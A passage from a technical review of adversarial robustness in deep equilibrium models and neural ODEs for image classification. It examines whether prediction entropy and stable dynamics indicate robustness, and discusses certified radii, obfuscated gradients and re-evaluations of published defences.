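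The eight-step limit is easy to include in the bound. If the solver stops at a state z that one more application of f would move by at most ρ, then z is within ρ/(1 − Lz) of the fixed point. Allowing for this error in both runs, and taking m at the state where the solver stopped, gives the radius

[m(1 − Lz)/Lh − 2ρ] / Lx

An unfinished computation thus reduces the guarantee by a known amount. The result holds for any solver because it depends only on the returned state.

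The constants are hard to find. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (2022) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant from input to output is intractable for large networks, so certificates rely on upper bounds. A simple bound multiplies the constants of successive operations and adds those of branches whose outputs are summed, so it can be very loose. A model can instead be trained with a built-in limit on the constant, as in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020). *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) modifies each operation in the multiscale design to limit Lz. The DEQs in the 2023 study have no such limit, so their prediction entropies cannot be converted into guaranteed radii.

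### Entropy and distance in a one-number model

With two classes, the prediction entropy is a function of the margin alone:

H = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + m / (1 + e^m)

It falls steadily as m grows. The radius also depends on Lz, Lx and Lh, which can vary independently of H. A model with one number as its state makes this visible:

z[t+1] = a z[t] + w · x, with p = sigmoid(k z)

The input x has two coordinates, w contains their weights, and k is the scale of the readout. In this example, x = (1, 0), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. For a below 1, the fixed point is w · x / (1 − a). The flip distance is the smallest ε that reaches the class boundary. The prediction flips when the attack brings w · x to 0, so the flip distance is the original w · x divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

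| Contraction factor a | Weights w | Readout scale k | Margin m | Entropy (nats) | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.365 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 9) | 1 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.1 |

Raising k from 1 to 3 triples both the margin and Lh. The entropy falls by a factor of about 20, but the attacker still needs the same perturbation.

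Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 weakens the contraction and raises the Lyapunov exponent from −0.693 to −0.105, but the entropy falls to 0.0005. According to the argument in Appendix B, lower entropy should accompany a smaller exponent. The fixed point moves five times as far in response to a given perturbation, but it also starts five times as far from the boundary, so the flip distance stays at 1. The flip distance is also 1 at the unstable value a = −2, where the entropy is 0.679.

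With the weights (1, 9), the clean image has the same state, margin and entropy as in the first row, because its second coordinate is 0 and the large weight on that coordinate has no effect. If an attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.1, the result is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is on the boundary. The entropy on the clean image therefore can't be used to detect this sensitivity to changes in the second coordinate.

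In all these cases, the bound m(1 − Lz)/(Lh Lx) equals the flip distance. Here Lz = a for the positive values in the table, Lh = k, and Lx is the sum of the absolute weights. The factors 1 − a and k cancel because both also appear in the margin.

Entropy also changes during the computation for reasons unrelated to robustness. With the values in the first row, plain repetition starts at z = 0 with an entropy of 0.693, which falls to 0.582 after one step and 0.367 after eight. The flip distance is 1 after every step, since z[t] is always a positive multiple of w · x. The entropy falls only because the state is moving from zero towards its fixed point.

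In this model, lowering entropy by adjusting the input can also reinforce a wrong prediction. With weights (1, 9), an attacker who lowers both coordinates by 0.15 moves the fixed point to −1, which is in the wrong class and has an entropy of 0.582. Any small adjustment of the input that lowers this entropy pushes the fixed point further below zero and increases confidence in the wrong class. A larger network may behave differently, because its intermediate predictions can favour a different class from the final one.

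### Many classes and the temperature

With more than two classes, entropy no longer determines even the margin. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin depends only on the two largest probabilities. If both are 0.5 and the rest are essentially 0, the entropy is 0.693 and the margin is 0. If the leading class has 0.55 and nine others have 0.05 each, the entropy rises to 1.677, but the margin also rises, to ln 11 ≈ 2.40.

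Going from the second distribution to the first lowers the entropy by almost 1 nat and reduces the margin to zero, because the probability that was spread over nine weak competing classes is now concentrated in a single strong one. A procedure that rewards low entropy can therefore, in principle, bring a prediction closer to flipping.

Entropy limits the margin to a range. For a given margin, entropy is lowest when only one rival has any probability and highest when all the rivals are equally likely. With ten classes, an entropy of 0.365 is compatible with any margin from 2 to about 4.93. The lower limit of this range follows from the two-class formula and holds for any number of classes, so an entropy below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 rules out a tie for first place.

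The readout scale, often expressed as a temperature T that divides the logits before softmax, adds another ambiguity. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes setting T far below 1 at test time, which can disrupt an attack's search. Dividing the logits by T divides both m and Lh by T, so the guaranteed radius and the true flip distance stay the same. Changing k from 1 to 3 in the one-number model is the same operation with T = 1/3. Comparing two models' entropies fairly would at least require putting their logits on a common scale.

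### When lower entropy does mean a larger safe radius

For two classes, lower entropy means a larger certified radius if the inputs or models being compared have the same value of (1 − Lz)/(Lh Lx). The simplest way to meet this condition is to compare inputs within one model, using constants that hold for all of them. The radius is then proportional to m, and H falls as m grows. The radius applies to the current prediction, whether or not it is correct, so if an attacker has already pushed an image across the boundary, low entropy makes the mistake harder to undo.

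For ten classes, the same constants are not enough, because the ranges of margin possible at different entropies overlap. If one input has an entropy of 0.365, another is certain to have a larger margin only if its entropy is below about 0.043. A smaller reduction is enough if the probabilities keep the same pattern, for example if all the other classes remain equally likely and only the top class's lead changes.

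Whether the true flip distance also grows depends on how sensitive the margin is to the input along the way to the boundary. For two classes, Panahi and colleagues estimate this distance by dividing the size of the logit by its sensitivity to the input at the starting point. The estimate is exact when the logit changes at a constant rate, as in their two-class Gaussian model. If the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, the logit is twice the distance from the boundary, and inputs at distances of 1 and 2 have entropies of 0.365 and 0.090. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the logit is eight times the distance, and an input at distance 1 has an entropy of only 0.003. Within each data set, lower entropy corresponds to greater distance, but the same distance gives very different entropies in the two.

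## Experiments on whether stable iteration makes a model robust

The 2023 proposal uses prediction entropy as a sign of instability, so entropy's value as a warning of adversarial vulnerability depends on whether stable models are harder to fool. Researchers have tested this without measuring entropy. They have made solvers converge more reliably, penalised layers for amplifying changes in the state, and built models whose states should return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Some of these models seemed very robust at first, but were much less robust against attacks that did not rely on the usual gradient.

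### Gradients from a solver that has not converged

To attack a DEQ with PGD, one has to know how the fixed point moves when the input changes. Differentiating the equation z* = f(z*; x) gives this directly, without going back through the solver's steps. If the input and the state are single numbers, the result is

dz*/dx = f_x / (1 − f_z)

where f_x and f_z are the rates at which f changes with x and with z. In a real DEQ, f_z is a large matrix called the Jacobian, and a second run of a solver takes the place of the division.

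The formula holds only at a fixed point. In the runaway example f(z; x) = 2z + x, three plain repetitions from 0 give z = 7x, which rises by 7 for each unit of x, but the formula gives 1/(1 − 2) = −1. An attacker who follows the formula pushes x in the wrong direction and makes the prediction safer.

Yang and colleagues (2022) found that PGD failed in a similar way on a DEQ they had trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The DEQ had about 10 million parameters, as many as a ResNet-18. With eight solver iterations for the state and seven for the gradient, the solver never came close to a fixed point. At every state, the gap between z and f(z; x) was more than 75% of the size of f(z; x).

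This model classified 78.24% of clean images correctly and 79.97% of the images that PGD-10 had perturbed, so the attack made it slightly more accurate. Running PGD for a thousand steps was no more effective. When Yang and colleagues instead applied f a few more times from the last state and differentiated those steps exactly, PGD-10 lowered accuracy to 37.07%. The Square attack, which needs no gradients, lowered it to 5.95%.

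PGD-AT had used the same faulty gradient to perturb the training images, so the model was probably trained on few effective attacks. This is a simpler explanation for the 5.95% than instability.

### Attacks on intermediate states

Yang and colleagues also tested two alternatives to classifying from the final state alone. The early-stopping defence uses the state that did best under ordinary PGD on separate images. The other defence averages all the states.

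Their intermediate-state attacks used either a few extra applications of f, as before, or a "simultaneous adjoint". The simultaneous adjoint keeps a running estimate of the backward solution while the forward solver runs, and updates it with the solver's own approximation of the inverse Jacobian. Each update provides a gradient for one state. An attacker can use one of these gradients or average them over all the states.

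The table gives results for two adversarially trained DEQs the size of ResNet-18. The 50-iteration model used the fixed-point formula in training. The eight-iteration model used gradients from extra applications of f. Its solver reached a final relative gap of 0.04, much closer to convergence than the failed model's solver. The third column gives accuracy under PGD-10 with the gradient computed through extra applications of f at the final state, and the fourth gives the lowest accuracy across the PGD-10 variants.

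| Model and defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Final-state attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 iterations, final state | 78.03 | 42.67 | 42.67 |
| 8 iterations, early state | 79.57 | 51.90 | 29.38 |
| 8 iterations, average of states | 79.67 | 49.02 | 47.12 |
| 50 iterations, final state | 73.51 | 36.70 | 36.70 |
| 50 iterations, early state | 86.98 | 73.93 | 12.44 |
| 50 iterations, average of states | 75.12 | 39.18 | 39.18 |

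Early stopping is the worst defence under the strongest attack, although it looks like the best under the final-state attack. In the 50-iteration model, early stopping accounts for a drop of more than 60 points. Averaging the states gives a small but real gain of about 4 points in one model and 2 in the other.

The DEQ with 50 solver iterations was less robust than the one with eight under every defence. The two models also differ in their training gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convergence, but it does not support the idea that more thorough convergence is enough to make a model robust.

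The DEQs also did not clearly outperform ordinary networks. With averaged states, the smaller DEQ kept 47.12% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.58% and 48.51% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. A DEQ with 48 million parameters kept 51.70% and 54.09%, compared with 56.60% and 52.19% for a WideResNet of the same size. Using the lower figure for each model, the smaller DEQ was 1.4 points behind and the larger one 0.5 points behind.

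AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD-10, but it was weaker on both of these DEQs. Yang and colleagues think AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives, which may not match the state that the defence uses. A better-matched attack might therefore reduce the DEQs' accuracy further.

### Penalising the Jacobian

A more direct way to stabilise a DEQ is to train it so that each step shrinks errors in the state. Near a fixed point, simply repeating the step converges if the Jacobian's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. A smaller radius makes the eventual convergence faster.

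Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, tried to stop the fixed points of DEQs from becoming harder to find during training. By the end of training, the solver can need more than three times as many steps as at the start. Calculating the spectral radius of the Jacobian J for every image would take too much compute, so they penalised the sum of J's squared entries instead. The square root of this sum is never smaller than the spectral radius.

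They estimate the sum without computing the whole matrix. They draw a random vector ε, multiply it by the Jacobian and take the squared length of the result, which on average equals the sum. The penalty added to the training loss is

γ ‖εᵀJ‖² / d

where d is the number of values in the state and γ sets the strength.

The bound can be loose. If a state has 100 values and each step halves them all, the spectral radius is 0.5, but the square root of the sum is 5. A high value therefore doesn't prove instability. The penalty also guarantees nothing about a particular image. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it eases the growing instability without removing its cause.

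The penalty does make the solver faster. On CIFAR-10, a multiscale DEQ needed 17 evaluations of f to reach 93.6% accuracy. With the penalty, six evaluations gave 93.1%, while stopping the original model after six gave 89.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the penalty cut the evaluations from 27 to 14 for the smaller of two models and lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. It also kept a language model from diverging in training.

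Predictions also became usable earlier. With a penalty strength of 0.6, the CIFAR-10 model classified 85.8% of images correctly after one evaluation of f. Such a model's early predictions would probably have lower entropy, but Bai and colleagues did not measure this.

Their main experiments measure speed and clean accuracy, with no attacks. Yang and colleagues came closest to attacking such a model. They trained a DEQ without adversarial examples, following the recipe in the Jacobian paper. Its accuracy on clean images was 38.81% at the first state, 82.62% at the second and 92.53% at the eighth. Ordinary PGD-10, with no special treatment of the solver, lowered accuracy to 2% at the first state and to 0% at every later one. A model can therefore settle on the right answer early and still have no measurable robustness.

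A synthetic experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests why. They trained a 200-parameter DEQ to reproduce a curve, using three penalty strengths, including zero. The penalty made f much flatter in the direction of the state and greatly sped up convergence. Yet all three models learned almost the same fixed point for each input, so an attacker who changed the input would have moved their outputs by almost the same amount.

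The same thing happens with f(z; x) = 0.9z + 0.1x and f(z; x) = 0.5z + 0.5x. Both have the fixed point z* = x, so a perturbation of x changes both outputs equally, even though the first map removes 10% of an error at each step and the second removes 50%. A penalty on the Jacobian with respect to the state does not prevent training from compensating through the weights on the input.

The penalty can also fail to stabilise a model under adversarial training. Yang and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on the eight-iteration DEQ whose solver had not converged, and the model still diverged. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) describes applying the penalty at a randomly chosen iteration rather than at the final state, because its computation could take more than 80 iterations and had to remain stable throughout.

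### Stable neural ODEs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, changes its state continuously instead of in separate steps:

dz/dt = f(z)

A solver integrates this equation from a starting state z(0) to a time T, and later layers use z(T). In the models discussed here, the image determines z(0) and is not used again, so these models are not iterative in the sense used so far. Classical stability theory fits them better, though, because perturbing the image perturbs only the starting state, which is the kind of disturbance Lyapunov's theorems cover.

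Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE that they could prove stable. It has two groups of values, x and z, linked by the same weights with opposite signs:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here σ is an increasing function and γ is a small damping factor. Without σ and γ, the equations rotate the combined state, so the distance between two states stays constant, whereas damping makes that distance shrink.

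They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. In one version, the stable block replaced only the first layer of a ten-layer ResNet. Its accuracy was 91.57% on clean images and 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. A comparable ResNet trained with TRADES had accuracies of 76.29% and 45.24%. After 1,000 PGD steps, the stable version's accuracy was still 55.43%.

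Huang and colleagues then tried two other attacks. The CW attack uses the difference between logits instead of the usual classification loss, so it still has a usable gradient when the model is very confident. It lowered the stable network's accuracy to 0%. SPSA, which estimates a direction by comparing the model's outputs for randomly shifted copies of the image, lowered it to 11.68%. The TRADES network's accuracy was 39.77% under CW and 65.97% under SPSA. When they made every layer of the stable network stable, including the classifier, its accuracy was 11.20% under CW and 15.10% under SPSA.

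They traced the false robustness to solvers that adjust the length of each time step according to their estimated error. These adjustments change with the input and disturb the gradient. Under 20-step PGD, a larger version of the network had 71.20% accuracy with an adaptive solver and 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. A neural ODE without the stable design had 42.69% accuracy with an adaptive solver and 0% with fixed steps.

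The fixed-step results are weaker evidence against the defence than the CW and SPSA results, which do not depend on the change of solver. Euler's method, the simplest of the fixed-step solvers, can make a stable rotation unstable. With a step of 1 and a rotation rate of 1, each Euler step lengthens the state by a factor of about 1.41. So the networks in the fixed-step tests were not necessarily stable in practice.

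The proof does not rule out the failure. A block that preserves distances passes the attacker's perturbation on at full strength, and the ordinary layers after it can amplify the perturbation. The theorem also does not establish how close the image is to a class boundary.

### SODEF and its re-evaluation

In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tried to make perturbations fade instead of preserving their size. Their method, SODEF, places a neural ODE between a network that extracts features from the image and the final classification layer. They aim for the features of each class to start near a stable equilibrium, so that the state moves back towards it after a small disturbance.

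An equilibrium is stable in this sense if all the eigenvalues of the ODE's Jacobian have negative real parts. Kang and colleagues encourage this with a training penalty based on a condition that is easier to compute. Every diagonal entry should be negative, and its absolute value should exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) satisfies this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.62 and −1.38. Another term in the loss penalizes large values of f(z(0)), so that the features start close to an equilibrium. These penalties do not guarantee that the trained model meets either condition. Kang and colleagues also prove that if the features fill a continuous region, they cannot all be stable equilibria.

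Stable equilibria for different classes might still lie close together. SODEF therefore uses a fixed final layer whose class vectors point as far apart as possible. Adding only this layer to an ordinary neural ODE raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12.9% to 47.6% under a one-step gradient attack, but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD.

Kang and colleagues tested the full method against the one-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack, none of which was designed for SODEF. When they attached it to a network already trained with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at a limit of 8/255, with almost no loss on clean images.

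The results for the four individual attacks in AutoAttack give a reason for doubt. Against TRADES alone, the gradient-free Square attack was the weakest, leaving 59.12% accuracy. Against SODEF it was the strongest, leaving 62.21%, while the three gradient-based attacks left between 64.15% and 82.92%. An attacker with gradients has more information than one without, so this reversal suggests the gradients had become less useful.

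An experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looks even more impressive. The feature extractor had no adversarial training, and the attacker could change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.87% when the ODE ran until T = 5, 30.66% at T = 7, and 79.10% at T = 10. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 88% throughout. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra time perturbations have to fade.

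The gradients also fade as a model runs for longer. In a simple example, the state is a single number z that follows dz/dt = z − z³, and the sign of z(T) decides the class. Positive states approach 1 and negative states approach −1, with the boundary at 0. An attack must shift a starting state of 0.5 by more than 0.5 to change its class, whatever the value of T. But the derivative of z(T) with respect to that starting state falls from 0.65 at T = 1 to 0.00036 at T = 5 and to less than 0.00000002 at T = 10. Rounding and solver error can swamp a gradient that small. Running this model for longer therefore makes it harder to attack with gradients without making it more robust.

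The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. Between T = 1 and T = 10, accuracy rose from 17.20% to 86.88% under the main gradient attack, but only from 84.67% to 86.75% under Square. Square was weak even at T = 1, so once the gradient attacks failed, no strong attack remained in the set.

The one-number model also helps explain why Storm and colleagues found that stretching is largest near class boundaries. States on either side of 0 move apart, even though both end at stable points. A model that sends different starting states to different equilibria must have such a boundary somewhere, and the stability of the equilibria does not determine how close the boundary is to a given image.

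Kang and colleagues themselves found more direct evidence of misleading gradients. On CIFAR-10, with no adversarial training and perturbations limited to 0.1, SODEF's accuracy under PGD was 55.59%. When they computed the attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 and tested SODEF on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 34%. An attacker with full knowledge of SODEF could use the same images, so 55.59% overestimates its robustness to perturbations of this size. Kang and colleagues suggest gradient obfuscation as a possible reason.

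*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested the version built on TRADES. The original evaluation had included a test on images transferred from an AutoAttack run against the TRADES model, but AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails. Since TRADES resists many attacks, most of the transferred images contained no perturbation. AutoAttack also doesn't strengthen a perturbation further once it has caused a mistake, so its successful images may transfer poorly.

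Croce and colleagues instead perturbed every image to raise the TRADES model's loss, using 100 steps of a PGD variant with three different loss functions, and then tested SODEF on the perturbed images. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for TRADES alone under AutoAttack. For perturbations limited by Euclidean distance, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. These differences are small, but SODEF no longer showed the reported gain of about 4 points. The attack used no information about the ODE, so an adaptive attack could lower SODEF's accuracy further. Croce and colleagues did not retest the CIFAR-100 model that had scored 79.10%.

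### A Lyapunov function for a deep equilibrium model

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, applied the same idea to DEQs. Their model, LyaDEQ, reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 64 numbers with a ResNet-20 and passes them to a small DEQ. A stability module and a layer that separates the classes then process the DEQ's output.

The module learns a Lyapunov function V, which must fall as the state moves. The direction of motion is F(z) = f(z; x) − z. If this direction does not lower V quickly enough, the module subtracts just enough of V's gradient to make it do so. If the state always follows the corrected direction, V falls at least exponentially.

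This guarantee does not rule out adversarial examples. In Chu and colleagues' formulas, V is zero at z = 0 and positive everywhere else, for every image. The corrected motion therefore leads towards zero, not towards a separate fixed point for each image. Lyapunov stability also covers changes to the starting state, not to the input.

Chu and colleagues tested LyaDEQ with PGD and I-FGSM, which is nearly the same attack but starts from the clean image instead of a randomly shifted one. Both attacks took between two and ten steps, depending on the perturbation limit. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original DEQ had an accuracy of 11.12% and LyaDEQ 43.96%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 3.10% and 19.55%. Neither model had adversarial training. The tests did not include gradient-free attacks, adversarial images transferred from other models, or attacks adapted to the solver or the stability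 module.

Several results suggest that the attacks were too weak. Ordinary convolutional networks kept between 35% and 37% accuracy under the same PGD at 8/255, although they had no defence either. The standard DEQ that Yang and colleagues attacked with ten PGD steps had fallen to 0%. LyaDEQ's accuracy also barely changed with the perturbation limit, falling from 45.04% at 2/255 to 43.96% at 8/255. A limit four times as large gives the attacker far more possible images, so a near-constant result more often means that the attack is stuck, though Chu and colleagues count it as an advantage.

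At 8/255, LyaDEQ trained with TRADES kept 72.42% accuracy under I-FGSM but only 48.33% under PGD, which is also odd. PGD adds a random starting point, but that should not lower accuracy by 24 points if both attacks are finding the worst perturbations. The 72.42% certainly overestimates robust accuracy, and the 43.96% for LyaDEQ without adversarial training deserves little confidence until someone repeats the test with Square and an intermediate-state attack.

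On the MNIST digits, adding only the stability module made the model easier to fool, even with a weak attack. Under PGD at 8/255, the original DEQ kept 45.23% accuracy, LyaDEQ without the class-separating layer kept 23.23%, and LyaDEQ with the layer kept 50.35%. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop without the layer to stable points of different classes lying too close together.

### Certified models

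Certified models rely on a proof of robustness instead of a search for attacks. Monotone and contractive DEQs have exactly one fixed point, which a suitable solver is guaranteed to reach. This alone doesn't make a prediction robust, so a certificate also needs a bound on how much the scores can change, such as the radius derived earlier from the margin and the Lipschitz constants.

This approach restricts the layer and usually limits the model to a small size. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the monotone DEQ has about 1 million parameters and reaches 89.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while their multiscale DEQ has 10 million and reaches 93.6% without the penalty. Yang and colleagues cite these restrictions and the limited scalability of certification as their reason for studying general DEQs.

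Chu and colleagues also attacked IBP-MonDEQ, a monotone model by Wei and Kolter that computes upper and lower limits for its outputs by passing a range of possible values for each pixel through the network. On MNIST, it classified 99.29% of images correctly without an attack and 94.57% under PGD at 8/255, far more than LyaDEQ did under PGD. However, 8/255 is a small perturbation for MNIST, where Kang and colleagues used a limit of 0.3, nearly ten times as large. On CIFAR-10, IBP-MonDEQ's accuracy was 80.25% on clean images and 23.58% under attack. Since no attack can succeed on an image with a valid certificate, at most 23.58% of the CIFAR-10 test images could have had a certified correct answer at 8/255.

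## Prediction entropy of clean and attacked inputs

Even if prediction entropy is a poor measure of stability, it could help detect attacks or identify clean images that are easy to attack. The measurements in the 2023 study are relevant only to detecting attacks.

### Entropy in adversarially trained DEQs

Yang and colleagues compared clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images in a DEQ they had trained adversarially. The perturbed images tended to have higher entropy at the final state. They also followed a single image through the solver's iterations. Entropy fell for the clean version, which the model classified correctly, but stayed high at every state for the perturbed version, which the model misclassified.

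They then repeated the comparison at the final state with 144 attacks on each model. Every attack was PGD-10 with a gradient taken through extra applications of f from one of the solver's states. The attacks covered all combinations of eight states, one to nine extra applications, and full or half steps. For each attack, they calculated P, the percentage of images whose clean version had lower entropy than the perturbed version, and ΔH, the mean clean entropy minus the mean perturbed entropy. They report that P averaged above 75% and that ΔH was negative for every attack.

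The size of the difference depended on the attack and the training method. The table gives an upper limit for the lowest P among the 144 attacks and a lower limit for the largest rise in mean entropy. "Random states" means that the training loss came from randomly chosen intermediate states.

| Training | Lowest P, at most (%) | Largest rise in mean entropy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 72.98 | 0.2133 |
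| PGD-AT, random states | 68.79 | 0.1337 |
| TRADES | 75.88 | 0.1368 |
| TRADES, random states | 76.63 | 0.1445 |

With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.21 in entropy is about 9% of the maximum for ten classes, 2.30. The increase is common across images but fairly small on average.

All 144 attacks raise the classification loss and differ only in how they estimate the gradient. The result therefore does not depend on one particular gradient estimate, but an attacker with a different aim could get a different result.

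P also counts every validation image, including those that the attack failed to change and those that the model had already misclassified. The TRADES model classified 74.92% of clean test images correctly and 50.46% under the strongest of these PGD attacks, so the attack changed the prediction from right to wrong for about 24% of images. If entropy rose for three quarters of all images, at least two thirds of those rises occurred without such a change. This calculation is approximate, because the accuracies come from the test set and from the state before the last one, but it still shows that most of the rises did not accompany a successful attack.

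To test directly whether runs with high entropy are more prone to errors, one would group the images by entropy and compare the groups' error rates.

### Equal convergence, different entropy

The relative error at the solver's final state, ‖f(z; x) − z‖ / ‖f(z; x)‖, had similar distributions for clean and perturbed images. This suggests that the higher entropy of perturbed images was not due to the solver failing to finish. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues say that perturbed inputs have higher entropy "although converging similarly".

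This is evidence against interpreting prediction entropy as a measure of convergence. If incomplete convergence caused the higher entropy, the perturbed images should also have had larger errors.

The earlier one-number model, f(z; x) = 0.5z + x with class probability sigmoid(z), produces the same pattern. Suppose the clean input is x = 1 and an attacker lowers it by 1.3, to −0.3, which makes the prediction wrong. After eight steps, the entropy is 0.367 on the clean input, as before, and 0.650 on the perturbed one. The relative error is 0.2% in both runs because both approach their fixed points at the same rate. The perturbed run has higher entropy only because its fixed point, −0.6, is closer to the class boundary than the clean fixed point, 2.

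The perturbed images could still have less stable fixed points than the clean images, even though the solver reaches both equally well by measured error. As the runaway example showed, a solver can reach a fixed point that plain repetition would move away from. Comparing the spectral radius of the Jacobian at the clean and perturbed fixed points would test whether the perturbed ones are less stable.

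### How the attack and the training affect the gap

An attack that raises the classification loss lowers the probability of the correct class. If the model starts out confident and correct, the attack first makes its prediction less certain. Once the image has crossed the decision boundary, raising the loss further makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

In the one-number model with x = 1, an attacker needs to lower x by 1 to reach the boundary. Larger changes give the following results.

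| Reduction in x | Fixed point | Entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.365 | correct |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.582 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | tie |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.582 | wrong |
| 2 | −2 | 0.365 | wrong |
| 3 | −4 | 0.090 | wrong |

The attacked image has higher entropy than the clean one when the perturbation is less than twice the flip distance (the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary), and lower entropy when it is more. This also holds for any two-class model whose logit changes at a constant rate along the attack. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the size of the entropy gap but not its sign.

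Adversarial training makes a rise in entropy more likely because it increases the flip distance of many images. The 2023 DEQs still classified about half of the test images correctly under attack. Judging by these attacks, the flip distance of those images was larger than the perturbation limit, so the two-class rule predicts that their entropy would rise. No dynamical explanation is necessary, and the same reasoning applies to an adversarially trained network that does not iterate. Yang and colleagues compared entropies only in DEQs, so their results do not show whether the gap is related to iteration.

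The rule may also explain why entropy did not rise for every image. When the model already misclassifies a clean image, raising the loss pushes the image further into the wrong class, which lowers its entropy if there are only two classes. The four DEQs misclassified between 21% and 25% of clean test images, about the same as the share of images whose entropy did not rise. These may not be the same images, and other explanations are possible with ten classes. For example, an attack can lower entropy by taking probability that was spread over many wrong classes and concentrating it on one of them.

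In a network without adversarial training, the flip distance is often far below the usual limit. In the experiments described earlier, ordinary PGD reduced a standard DEQ to 0% accuracy. If most of its images crossed the boundary in less than half the permitted distance, the two-class rule would predict lower entropy after the attack, the opposite of the 2023 result. Storm and colleagues' attack on a handwritten 9 in an undefended network continued well into the region for 4, which illustrates the first step of this argument.

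The entropy of an attacked input also depends on the attacker's objective. An attacker who looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops at the decision boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied, so the entropy is at least about 0.693 for any number of classes. But PGD can continue past the boundary until it runs out of steps.

Even two attacks that continue beyond the decision boundary can end with very different entropies, because the classification loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. When this probability is almost 0, the other nine classes might share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of about ln 9 ≈ 2.20, or one wrong class might have nearly all of it, which gives an entropy close to 0. An attacker can aim for low entropy by choosing a wrong class and raising its probability.

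Some training methods change entropy by design, so an entropy value means little unless the reader knows how the model was trained. Label smoothing trains a network to give slightly less than full probability to the correct class. If the target is 0.91 for that class and 0.01 for each of nine others, a network that matches it exactly has an entropy of 0.500 on every training image, however close the image is to the boundary. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, which also tends to raise entropy. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes logit squeezing as a proposed defence whose robustness later work questioned. It also cites an argument that neither method is enough by itself, although adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs can produce substantial robustness. Researchers had therefore already tried to defend networks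 by raising entropy before the 2023 proposal to lower it.

The two adversarial training methods in the 2023 study show a smaller version of this problem. The same change to the training loss, random-state training, lowered both P and the rise in mean entropy in the PGD-AT models but slightly raised both in the TRADES models.

### From a difference in entropy to a detector

Detecting an attack is harder than the task P measures. P compares the clean and perturbed versions of the same image, but a detector receives only one version and must classify it as clean or perturbed.

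Suppose that four clean images have entropies of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and that an attack adds 0.1 to each. P is then 100%. But the attacked image has the higher entropy in only 10 of the 16 possible pairs of one clean and one attacked image, or 62.5%. A detector that flags every entropy above 0.55 catches three of the four attacked images and wrongly flags two of the four clean ones, because entropy varies more between images than the attack changes it. An entropy detector could therefore be considerably less accurate than P values of around 75% suggest.

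A detector can still make an attack harder. In the one-number model, a prediction has an entropy above 0.6 when its logit is between about −0.905 and 0.905. If the system rejects these predictions, an attacker starting from x = 1 has to lower x by about 1.45 instead of 1. The detector would therefore stop the attack if the perturbation limit were 1.2, but not if it were 2. However, the system also rejects clean images near the boundary, including ones it would classify correctly.

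This gain depends on how far the attacker can move an image, so a detector needs testing against attacks designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection schemes from seven papers. Many failed to detect adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They defeated all ten by designing a loss function for each, including in tests where the attacker had no direct access to the model. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

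For an entropy detector, one such loss would reward both a wrong classification and low entropy:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − cH(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation, y is the correct class, L is the classification loss and c is the weight on entropy. In a two-class model, lowering entropy while the prediction is still correct strengthens the correct answer and so reduces the loss, which the attacker wants to increase. After the image crosses the decision boundary, lowering entropy increases the loss. An attacker can therefore start with c = 0 and increase it once the prediction is wrong.

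All the attacks in the 2023 entropy comparison correspond to c = 0, so they show only how entropy changes when the attacker ignores it. A detector's reliability depends on how low an attacker could make the entropy while keeping the prediction wrong.

### Attacks on the uncertainty score

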